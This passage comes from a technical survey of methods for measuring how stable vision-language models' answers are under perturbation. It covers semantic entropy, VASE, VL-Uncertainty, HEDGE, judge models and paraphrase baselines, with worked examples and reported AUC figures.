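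The smaller differences are uncertain. If the control used all 195 MedFrameQA examples that passed the screen for position references, and the two rates are independent, the 4-point difference for Gemini-Flash 3 has a standard error of about three points. The 7-point difference for Gemini-Pro 3.1 is more convincing, at nearly three standard errors.

Subtracting any-flip rates also understates the effect of reordering, because an example that flips from noise can't be counted again when reordering would also flip it. Suppose noise would flip 40% of examples at least once and reordering, independently, would flip 30%. Together they flip 58%, so subtracting 40% leaves only 18 points for reordering. Dividing those 18 points by the 60% of examples that noise leaves unchanged would recover the 30%, but only if the two causes are independent, which is unlikely because both should mainly affect examples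 with small margins.

Paruchuri and colleagues therefore treat the difference as an estimate of excess instability, not a count of the flips that reordering caused. They warn that the difference can be negative and that their calculation doesn't propagate the uncertainty in each rate. They also found that the share attributed to ordering was too unstable to use at temperatures of 0.7 and above.

The control does not cover the Claude and ChatGPT models, so an unknown part of those models' any-flip rates in Facet-Probe may be ordinary variation between runs. The same may be true of much of GPT-5.5's rate in Kim and colleagues' portrait test.

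### Comparing one change with another

A same-input control shows whether changing the input matters at all, but not whether the particular content of the change matters, because the model might react the same way to any edit. For example, when Yang and colleagues tested the text model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%, so the first figure by itself is weak evidence of gender bias.

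They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase of the same original that changes a similar share of the tokens. The shares have to match because paraphrases that change more tokens flip the answer more often. On a question about whether a patient could manage at home, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate rose from 6% for paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens to 14% for those that changed 60%.

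For measures based on probabilities, a paired t-test compares the targeted edit's effect on each example with the paraphrase's effect on the same example. The flip rate gives only one value per dataset, so a bootstrap replaces the t-test. It resamples the examples 1,000 times, keeping each example's targeted edit and paraphrase together, and counts how often the targeted edit still has the higher flip rate.

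Yang and colleagues applied this to an earlier study reporting that gender and writing style influenced medical advice from language models. They tested four kinds of edit on three yes/no decisions, using five measures and two Llama models, for 120 tests in total. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and none of those involved gender. All five involved the smaller model and more expressive language, such as added exclamations.

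Comparing the edits only with repeated answers to the same input would have led to a different conclusion. When Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model had effects larger than sampling noise. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with those of the paraphrases.

The study used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the medical meaning, which would raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect. But the method does detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Gender may still have a small effect on the medical decisions, but the results don't support the claim that these models are especially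 sensitive to it.

Wani and colleagues' empty boxes are a baseline of this kind for text overlays on images, because they cover the same area without the instruction. A researcher who claims that a model has trouble with translated questions in particular would have to show that translation flips more answers than rewording in the original language does. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer stays the same under harmless changes doesn't need this second baseline, since flips caused by paraphrases are what they want to count.

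## Extending the measure to free-form answers

A model can describe one photograph in ten ways without contradicting itself. "Two monarch butterflies on a purple flower", "A pair of monarchs resting on a purple bloom" and eight more rewordings are ten different strings, so each has a share of 1/10 and the answer entropy is ln 10 (2.30 nats), the maximum for ten answers. The flip rate is 9/9 and the pairwise disagreement is 1. All three values would be the same if the captions named ten different animals.

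The clean-up rules for one-word answers can't fix this, because changing capitals or hyphens doesn't turn one of these sentences into the other. The variants, runs and formulas can stay as they are, but replies with the same meaning now have to count as the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for text models in 2023. It measures the spread over groups of replies that mean the same thing. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, group replies about medical images in this way:

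1. Sample several replies to the question at a high temperature, so that they can differ.
2. Take the replies in order and compare each one with the groups formed so far. A small language model trained on entailment decides whether one sentence follows from another. Two replies have the same meaning only if each entails the other.
3. Add the reply to the group it matches. If it matches none, start a new group.
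4. Give each group c a probability p(c), and compute H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Suppose a model gives these six replies to "What is the woman doing?"

| Reply | Result of the comparison | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riding a bicycle | Starts the first group | A |
| She is riding a bike | Entails A, and A entails it | A |
| The woman is cycling | Entails A, and A entails it | A |
| Pushing a bicycle | Contradicts A | B |
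| She is pushing a bike | Entails B, and B entails it | B |
| Riding a red bicycle | Entails A, but A does not entail it | C |

The strings are all different, so their entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. The groups have shares of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.01 nats. If the last reply had joined group A, the semantic entropy would be 0.64 nats. More than a third of it therefore comes from the bicycle's colour, which was not part of the question.

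The group probability in step 4 can be the group's share of the replies, as in this example, or it can be calculated from the probabilities the model gave them. Liao and colleagues multiply the token probabilities of each reply and add up the products within a group, which gives short replies more weight. Suppose ten replies split evenly between two meanings and every token has a probability of 0.8, but one meaning takes five tokens to express and the other fifteen. After normalisation, the short meaning has 90% of the weight and the entropy is 0.32 nats, compared with 0.69 when each group's probability is its share of the replies.

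The most direct way to extend answer entropy to free-form answers would be to collect one greedy reply per variant, group the replies by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. The multimodal methods below instead sample replies from perturbed inputs, so their scores mix sampling noise with the effect of the perturbation. They are designed to detect hallucinations (replies that the image does not support) and are tested on how well a high score identifies wrong answers.

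### Perturbing the image and the question together

In *VL-Uncertainty*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024) combine semantic entropy with perturbations of both the image and the question. They blur the image at five increasing strengths and have the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reword the question at five increasing temperatures. They pair the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest, then sample one reply per pair. A language model groups replies that entail each other. If the entropy over the groups exceeds 1, they classify the model's original answer as a hallucination.

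The method flags an answer when the entropy exceeds 1. With five replies and natural logarithms, a 3-1-1 split between meanings has an entropy of 0.95 and a 2-2-1 split has 1.05, so the method flags an answer only when no meaning has a majority. On a question with two possible answers, the entropy never exceeds 1, in nats or in bits, so the method would never flag an answer. The same threshold therefore doesn't suit both free-form and yes/no questions.

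On MM-Vet, a benchmark of 218 free-form questions, VL-Uncertainty correctly classified 82.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers as hallucinated or not, compared with 72.5% for ordinary semantic entropy. Across ten models, the gain over semantic entropy ranged from 0.9 to 11.0 percentage points. These accuracies are hard to interpret without each model's error rate, because flagging every answer as hallucinated would give an accuracy equal to that rate, and flagging none would give one minus that rate.

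The settings may also fit this benchmark too closely. The standard blur radii, 0.6 to 1.4, gave 82.1%, while 0.6 to 1.0 gave 74.3% and 0.5 to 2.5 gave 76.2%. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter rewording model with its 7-billion-parameter version lowered the result to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to larger models adding unnecessary details to the question. But the standard settings beat every alternative by several points on the same 218 questions, as one would expect if they had been chosen using those questions.

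### Comparing clean images with spoiled ones

Liao and colleagues see a dilemma in perturbing medical images. Strong changes can destroy the features that a diagnosis depends on, while models that rely heavily on the question's wording may ignore weak ones. Their method, VASE, uses both. It samples ten replies at a temperature of 1.0, each from a slightly cropped, rotated, shifted or re-lit copy of the image. It then estimates a second distribution of replies from a copy distorted by noise. After matching the groups across the two sets, it computes for each group

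score(c) = 2 × P(c | weakly changed image) − P(c | distorted image)

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. VASE is the entropy of these probabilities. The reason for the subtraction is that a meaning that stays just as probable when noise hides the image probably came from the wording of the question.

A high VASE score does not always mean that harmless changes alter the answer. Suppose all ten replies to the weakly changed images have one meaning, and replies to the distorted image split evenly between that meaning and another. The two meanings then score 1.5 and −0.5, and VASE is 0.37 nats. If the distorted image always produces the second meaning, VASE falls to 0.19. This drop fits the method's purpose, because an answer that disappears when the image is distorted probably depended on the image. But a model that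 always answers yes also gets zero, the best possible score.

Liao and colleagues tested VASE with two medical models. They report the AUC (also called AUROC) for ranking hallucinations above correct answers. For CheXagent on 12,143 open-ended questions about chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.878 for VASE and 0.865 for semantic entropy. On the 200 open-ended questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, it was 0.765 for VASE and 0.730 for semantic entropy. The second gain is larger but much less certain, because it comes from far fewer questions.

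Weak changes to the image contributed little to these gains. Adding them to ordinary semantic entropy lowered CheXagent's AUC on the X-ray questions from 0.865 to 0.863. Adding only the comparison with the distorted image raised it to 0.874, and adding both raised it to 0.878.

*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) only partly supports VASE's advantage. It tests several detection scores under the same procedure. It samples equal numbers of replies at a temperature of 1.0 from the original image and from copies with small geometric changes, colour changes and noise, then groups the replies in two ways, by mutual entailment and by the similarity of their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). The tests cover three models on VQA-RAD and on KvasirVQA-x1, a benchmark of endoscopy images.

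VASE usually scored higher than semantic entropy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the endoscopy images, its best AUC was 0.891, compared with 0.876 for semantic entropy on the same replies. But for LLaVA-Med on VQA-RAD, semantic entropy beat VASE under all four prompt styles when replies were grouped by entailment. Liao and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same model and benchmark.

The entropies in *HEDGE* are not directly comparable with those from other studies because its formula, as printed, exponentiates each group's total weight before normalising. If ten equally probable replies fall into groups of nine and one, the formula gives an entropy of 0.003 nats, whereas the groups' shares of the replies give 0.33. The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so this matters less for detecting hallucinations than for reporting how stable an answer is.

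*HEDGE* also includes RadFlag, a score that earlier researchers developed for medical models. RadFlag is the share of sampled replies whose meaning differs from that of a low-temperature baseline reply. Applied to perturbed images, it would be a flip rate for free-form text. In Liao and colleagues' tests with CheXagent, RadFlag detected errors about as well as semantic entropy, which is a more complex measure. RadFlag's AUC was 0.858 on the X-ray questions and 0.748 on the open-ended VQA-RAD questions, compared with 0.865 and 0.730 for semantic entropy.

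With a single reply, semantic entropy is always zero, so it cannot detect anything. Gautam and colleagues found that the AUC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQA-RAD improved sharply up to about ten replies per condition, but by at most 0.02 beyond 10 to 15. VASE reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.75, depending on the prompt and the grouping, with only one reply to the clean image and one to a perturbed copy.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) reports that semantic entropy and VASE need 20 or more generations plus an entailment model, and proposes a score that needs three forward passes and no sampling. *VIHD* (2026) keeps semantic entropy but, while the model generates the replies, intervenes in the layers that depend most on the image.

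### Changing only the image

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, argue that perturbing the image and the question together mostly measures sensitivity to wording. They paired each of several rewordings of a question with each of several noisy copies of its image, grouped the replies by meaning, and checked which inputs each group came from. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common rewording in a group accounted for 54% of the group's replies on average, and the most common noisy copy for 39%. The share for rewordings was higher in all four models they tested. This comparison is fair only if they used as many rewordings as noisy copies, because using fewer of either tends to raise its share.

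For someone studying whether rewording the question changes the answer, this effect is part of what they want to measure. It becomes a problem when one score combines the effects of rewording and image changes, and a reader takes that score as evidence about the image. Computing the spread separately for each perturbation family avoids this for free-form answers too.

The method of Huy and colleagues adds mild noise to the image, leaves the question unchanged and samples ten replies at a temperature of 1.0. An entailment model supplies distances between the replies, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The most central reply in each group k becomes its prototype, pₖ. If wₖ is the group's share of the replies and d is the distance between two prototypes, the score is

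U = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(pₖ, pⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs of different groups

Despite its name, this measure is not an entropy. If every two different meanings were at distance 1, it would be the probability that two replies drawn with replacement have different meanings, which is almost the same as the pairwise disagreement used for fixed answers. Because of the distances, a switch from "pouch" to "bag" counts less than a switch from "pouch" to "dog".

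Huy and colleagues also reran earlier methods. Their AUCs include:

| Benchmark and model | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Visual Semantic Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA, Gemma3-4B | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.778 |
| OK-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.758 | 0.731 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA, Gemma3-4B | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.715 |
| MM-Vet, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.781 |
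| MM-Vet, Gemma3-4B | 0.722 | 0.693 | 0.778 |

VL-Uncertainty does worse than ordinary semantic entropy in five of the six rows, including both rows for MM-Vet, the benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues compared their settings. Huy and colleagues used different models and were testing a competing method, so their results do not refute the original finding, but they make it doubtful that the gain carries over to other models.

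Most of the improvement over semantic entropy comes from the noise rather than the distances. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on A-OKVQA, adding noise alone raises the AUC of semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761, and switching to the new formula raises the AUC to 0.783. For Gemma3-4B, noise accounts for nearly all of the gain.

This seems to conflict with Liao and colleagues' finding that weak image changes did not help. The type of change may explain part of the difference, because Liao and colleagues used mostly geometric changes. When Huy and colleagues used small geometric changes instead of noise, Gemma3-4B's AUC was 0.742, about the same as the 0.745 with no change. The medical models may also have relied less on the image, as Liao and colleagues suggest.

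Noise is most useful when a model is confidently wrong. In one example from Huy and colleagues, the correct answer is "bag", but repeated sampling from the unchanged image produces only "pouch", so the semantic entropy is zero. Noisy copies of the image produce "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". On VILP, a benchmark of images that contradict what the question's wording suggests, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's AUC from 0.535, close to chance, to 0.650, but raised Gemma3-4B's by only 0.005. On some examples, the model gives the same wrong answer to every noisy copy, and the method fails.

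### Similarity scores

A simpler approach is to compute how similar two replies are and call them the same above a threshold. In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues count replies to two variants as consistent if the similarity of their sentence embeddings exceeds 0.7. They also report the average similarity without a threshold. For accuracy, they compare the characters of a reply with those of the reference answer and count the reply as correct if the match score is at least 85.

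The character threshold suits short replies with small spelling differences, but it would be a poor test of meaning. One common version of fuzzy matching doubles the number of characters that two strings share in the same order and divides by their combined length. "There is a fracture in the left wrist" and "There is no fracture in the left wrist" score 96 out of 100, while "sofa" and "couch" score 22. A threshold of 85 would therefore count the two contradictory sentences as the same answer and the two synonyms as different answers.

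Embeddings handle synonyms much better than exact matching does, but they can't reliably separate different answers, just as they can't reliably filter out bad rewordings. Chou and colleagues mention "person", "man" and "woman" as related terms that exact matching would treat as mismatches. Giving these terms partial credit is reasonable if the question is whether anyone is in the picture, but not if the question is who is in it.

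Chou and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, 49% of LLaVA-NeXT's pairs of replies were consistent when they reworded the question and 55% when they redrew the image in different artistic styles. They then made two small training updates on each test example to pull the model's replies towards a single answer. Consistency rose to 83% for reworded questions and 88% for restyled images, but accuracy rose only from 42.9% to 44.5% and from 17.6% to 19.0%, respectively. In one failure, the model consistently answered "barber shop" for a picture of a dental office.

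The grouping method can affect results more than the choice of perturbation. Huy and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the distance between replies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on A-OKVQA. The AUC was 0.685 with a small embedding model, 0.754 with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts word by word, and 0.783 with entailment. The AUC varied less across four kinds of image change, from 0.749 to 0.783. With the small embedding model, their method did worse than ordinary semantic entropy.

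In *HEDGE*, semantic entropy for LLaVA-Med's short-phrase replies about endoscopy images had an AUC of 0.797 when the replies were grouped by entailment and 0.654 when they were grouped by embedding similarity. Embeddings did better in other settings, especially for very short answers. The comparison also favoured embeddings, because Gautam and colleagues tuned the similarity threshold to maximise the AUC but left the entailment model fixed. A researcher without reference answers couldn't tune the threshold this way.

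Short replies often make sense only with the question, so Gautam and colleagues tried adding the question to each reply before grouping. They recommend this for one-word labels, especially when grouping by entailment, but their results give little support for it. In that setting, adding the question improved semantic entropy in only two of six combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 0.008. When grouping by embeddings, it lowered the AUC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQA-RAD from 0.778 to 0.651, probably because the shared text made all the replies look alike.

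### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can compare replies in the context of the question and ignore irrelevant details. Paruchuri and colleagues used Gemini Pro this way for the three Facet-Probe benchmarks with free-form answers, and checked it with ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Comparing meaning instead of exact text reduced the flip rates by 10 to 90 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Differences in wording therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent instability in some cases, but most of it remained in others.

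The question put to the judge matters as much as the judge's accuracy. Paruchuri and colleagues record whether each reply matches the reference answer, which misses changes from one wrong answer to another, as it does for short replies. This hides more instability in weaker models, since they have more wrong answers to switch between. Asking the judge whether two replies give the same answer to the question would catch these changes without needing a reference answer.

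Paruchuri and colleagues also say that the judge was prompted to assess equivalence, so it isn't fully clear which comparison it made. If its verdicts are only right or wrong, the extra flips under the judge on MultiModalQA must come from the judge and the exact comparison differing on which replies are correct, because a change from one wrong answer to another wouldn't count as a flip.

A judge's mistakes can look like instability in the model it judges. Suppose a model gives equivalent correct answers under all six orderings, and the judge misjudges each reply with an independent probability of 5%. The verdicts then disagree at least once on 26% of examples, which is similar to the flip rates of 24% to 26% for the four best models in Facet-Probe on mixed text and images. The real effect should be smaller because a judge is likely to make the same mistake on similar replies, but a judge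 that is right 95% of the time may still not be accurate enough for measuring an any-flip rate.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the replies. Paruchuri and colleagues, who were measuring this same weakness, shuffle the order inside the judging step to reduce it. When three language models did the harder task of classifying why an answer had flipped, their agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30). A sensible check is to submit the same replies to the judge twice, in different orders, and report how often its verdict changes.

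### Where grouping by meaning goes wrong

A zero-entropy test requires a very accurate entailment test. If ten replies all mean the same thing, the entailment test must match each of the last nine to the first. If it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each match, it accepts all nine only 63% of the time, so 37% of perfectly stable examples would appear unstable. The opposite error merges different answers and hides real flips.

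Grouping can also depend on the order of the replies. Suppose the entailment model labels "coat" and "jacket" as equivalent, and "jacket" and "windbreaker", but not "coat" and "windbreaker". If a new reply joins a group only when it matches the group's first member, the order coat, jacket, windbreaker gives two groups and an entropy of 0.64 nats. Starting with "jacket" gives one group and an entropy of zero. Gautam and colleagues remove this dependence on order by merging any replies connected through a chain of matches, but a chain can join replies that don't match directly, such as "coat" and "windbreaker".

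The flip rate avoids both problems because it doesn't require grouping the replies. For 27 variants, it takes 27 comparisons, one between each variant's reply and the original reply, while checking every pair among the 28 replies takes 378. The flip rate still depends on accurate comparisons.

Long replies cause a different kind of failure because they contain several claims. Two X-ray reports might both rule out a collapsed lung but differ on whether there is fluid around the heart. Neither report entails the other, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups, just as it would if they differed on every claim. Suppose each report makes eight independent claims, and each claim comes out the usual way 90% of the time. Two reports will match on any one claim 82% of the time, but on all eight only 20% of the time. For reports this long, semantic entropy approaches its maximum even when most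 of the content is stable.

Omissions are harder still to handle. "A man and a dog on a beach" entails "A man on a beach", but not the reverse, so the two-way test separates them although they don't contradict each other. Accepting entailment in one direction would merge them. But it would also link "A man on a beach" to both "A man with a dog on a beach" and "A man alone on a beach", and merging linked captions would put those two in one group although they contradict each other. There is no general rule for omissions because their importance depends on the use. Leaving out the dog may not matter in a caption, while leaving out a fracture in a medical report could matter more than any contradiction.

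Some questions also have many good answers. A model asked to title a photograph may give ten different, suitable titles. High semantic entropy then accurately describes the variety in the replies, but it is misleading as evidence of a fault. If the model samples its replies, repeating the unchanged input shows how much of this variety appears without perturbation. With greedy decoding, the repeats would show no variation, even though a small shift in the image could change the reply from one good title to another.

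### Converting the task into fixed-answer questions

When a user needs one fact from the image, asking for it directly is usually better. The chest X-ray benchmark that Liao and colleagues used includes questions about whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Only two answers are possible, so Liao and colleagues left these questions out of their open-ended test. An exact comparison can check whether the answers match without an entailment model, a similarity threshold or a judge.

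A researcher can replace the request for a description with a list of such questions. With ten variants of an X-ray, for example, the researcher can ask the model about each variant whether there is fluid around the lungs, whether a rib is broken and whether the heart is enlarged. Computing answer entropy separately for each question shows which findings are stable and which are not. This suits screening and other uses where the important findings are known in advance.

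But a fixed list of questions covers only the claims someone thought to include. If a model invents a pacemaker in two of ten reports and no question mentions pacemakers, the measure misses that instability. Fixed questions also don't test which findings the model includes in a report, because each question names the finding for it. A model may answer yes every time it is asked about a broken rib but mention the fracture in only some of its reports, so its yes/no answers can be stable while its reports are not.

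Asking for shorter replies is a smaller change, but it does not always help. Gautam and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with entailment grouping and the question added. On VQA-RAD, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.772 with one-word labels and 0.706 with full sentences. On the endoscopy benchmark, the AUC was lower with labels (0.742) than with sentences (0.843). The two prompts can also lead to different mistakes, so these figures don't compare two ways of measuring the same answers.

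Another option keeps the original task and applies the fixed questions to the model's reports. The model writes a full report for each variant, and a separate language model marks each listed finding in it as present, absent or not mentioned. If a fracture is marked present in six of ten reports, absent in one and not mentioned in three, the answer entropy for that finding is 0.90 nats, and the counts show that omission is the main problem. The method still depends on the second model's accuracy and misses findings outside the list, but it measures the reports that users would receive.
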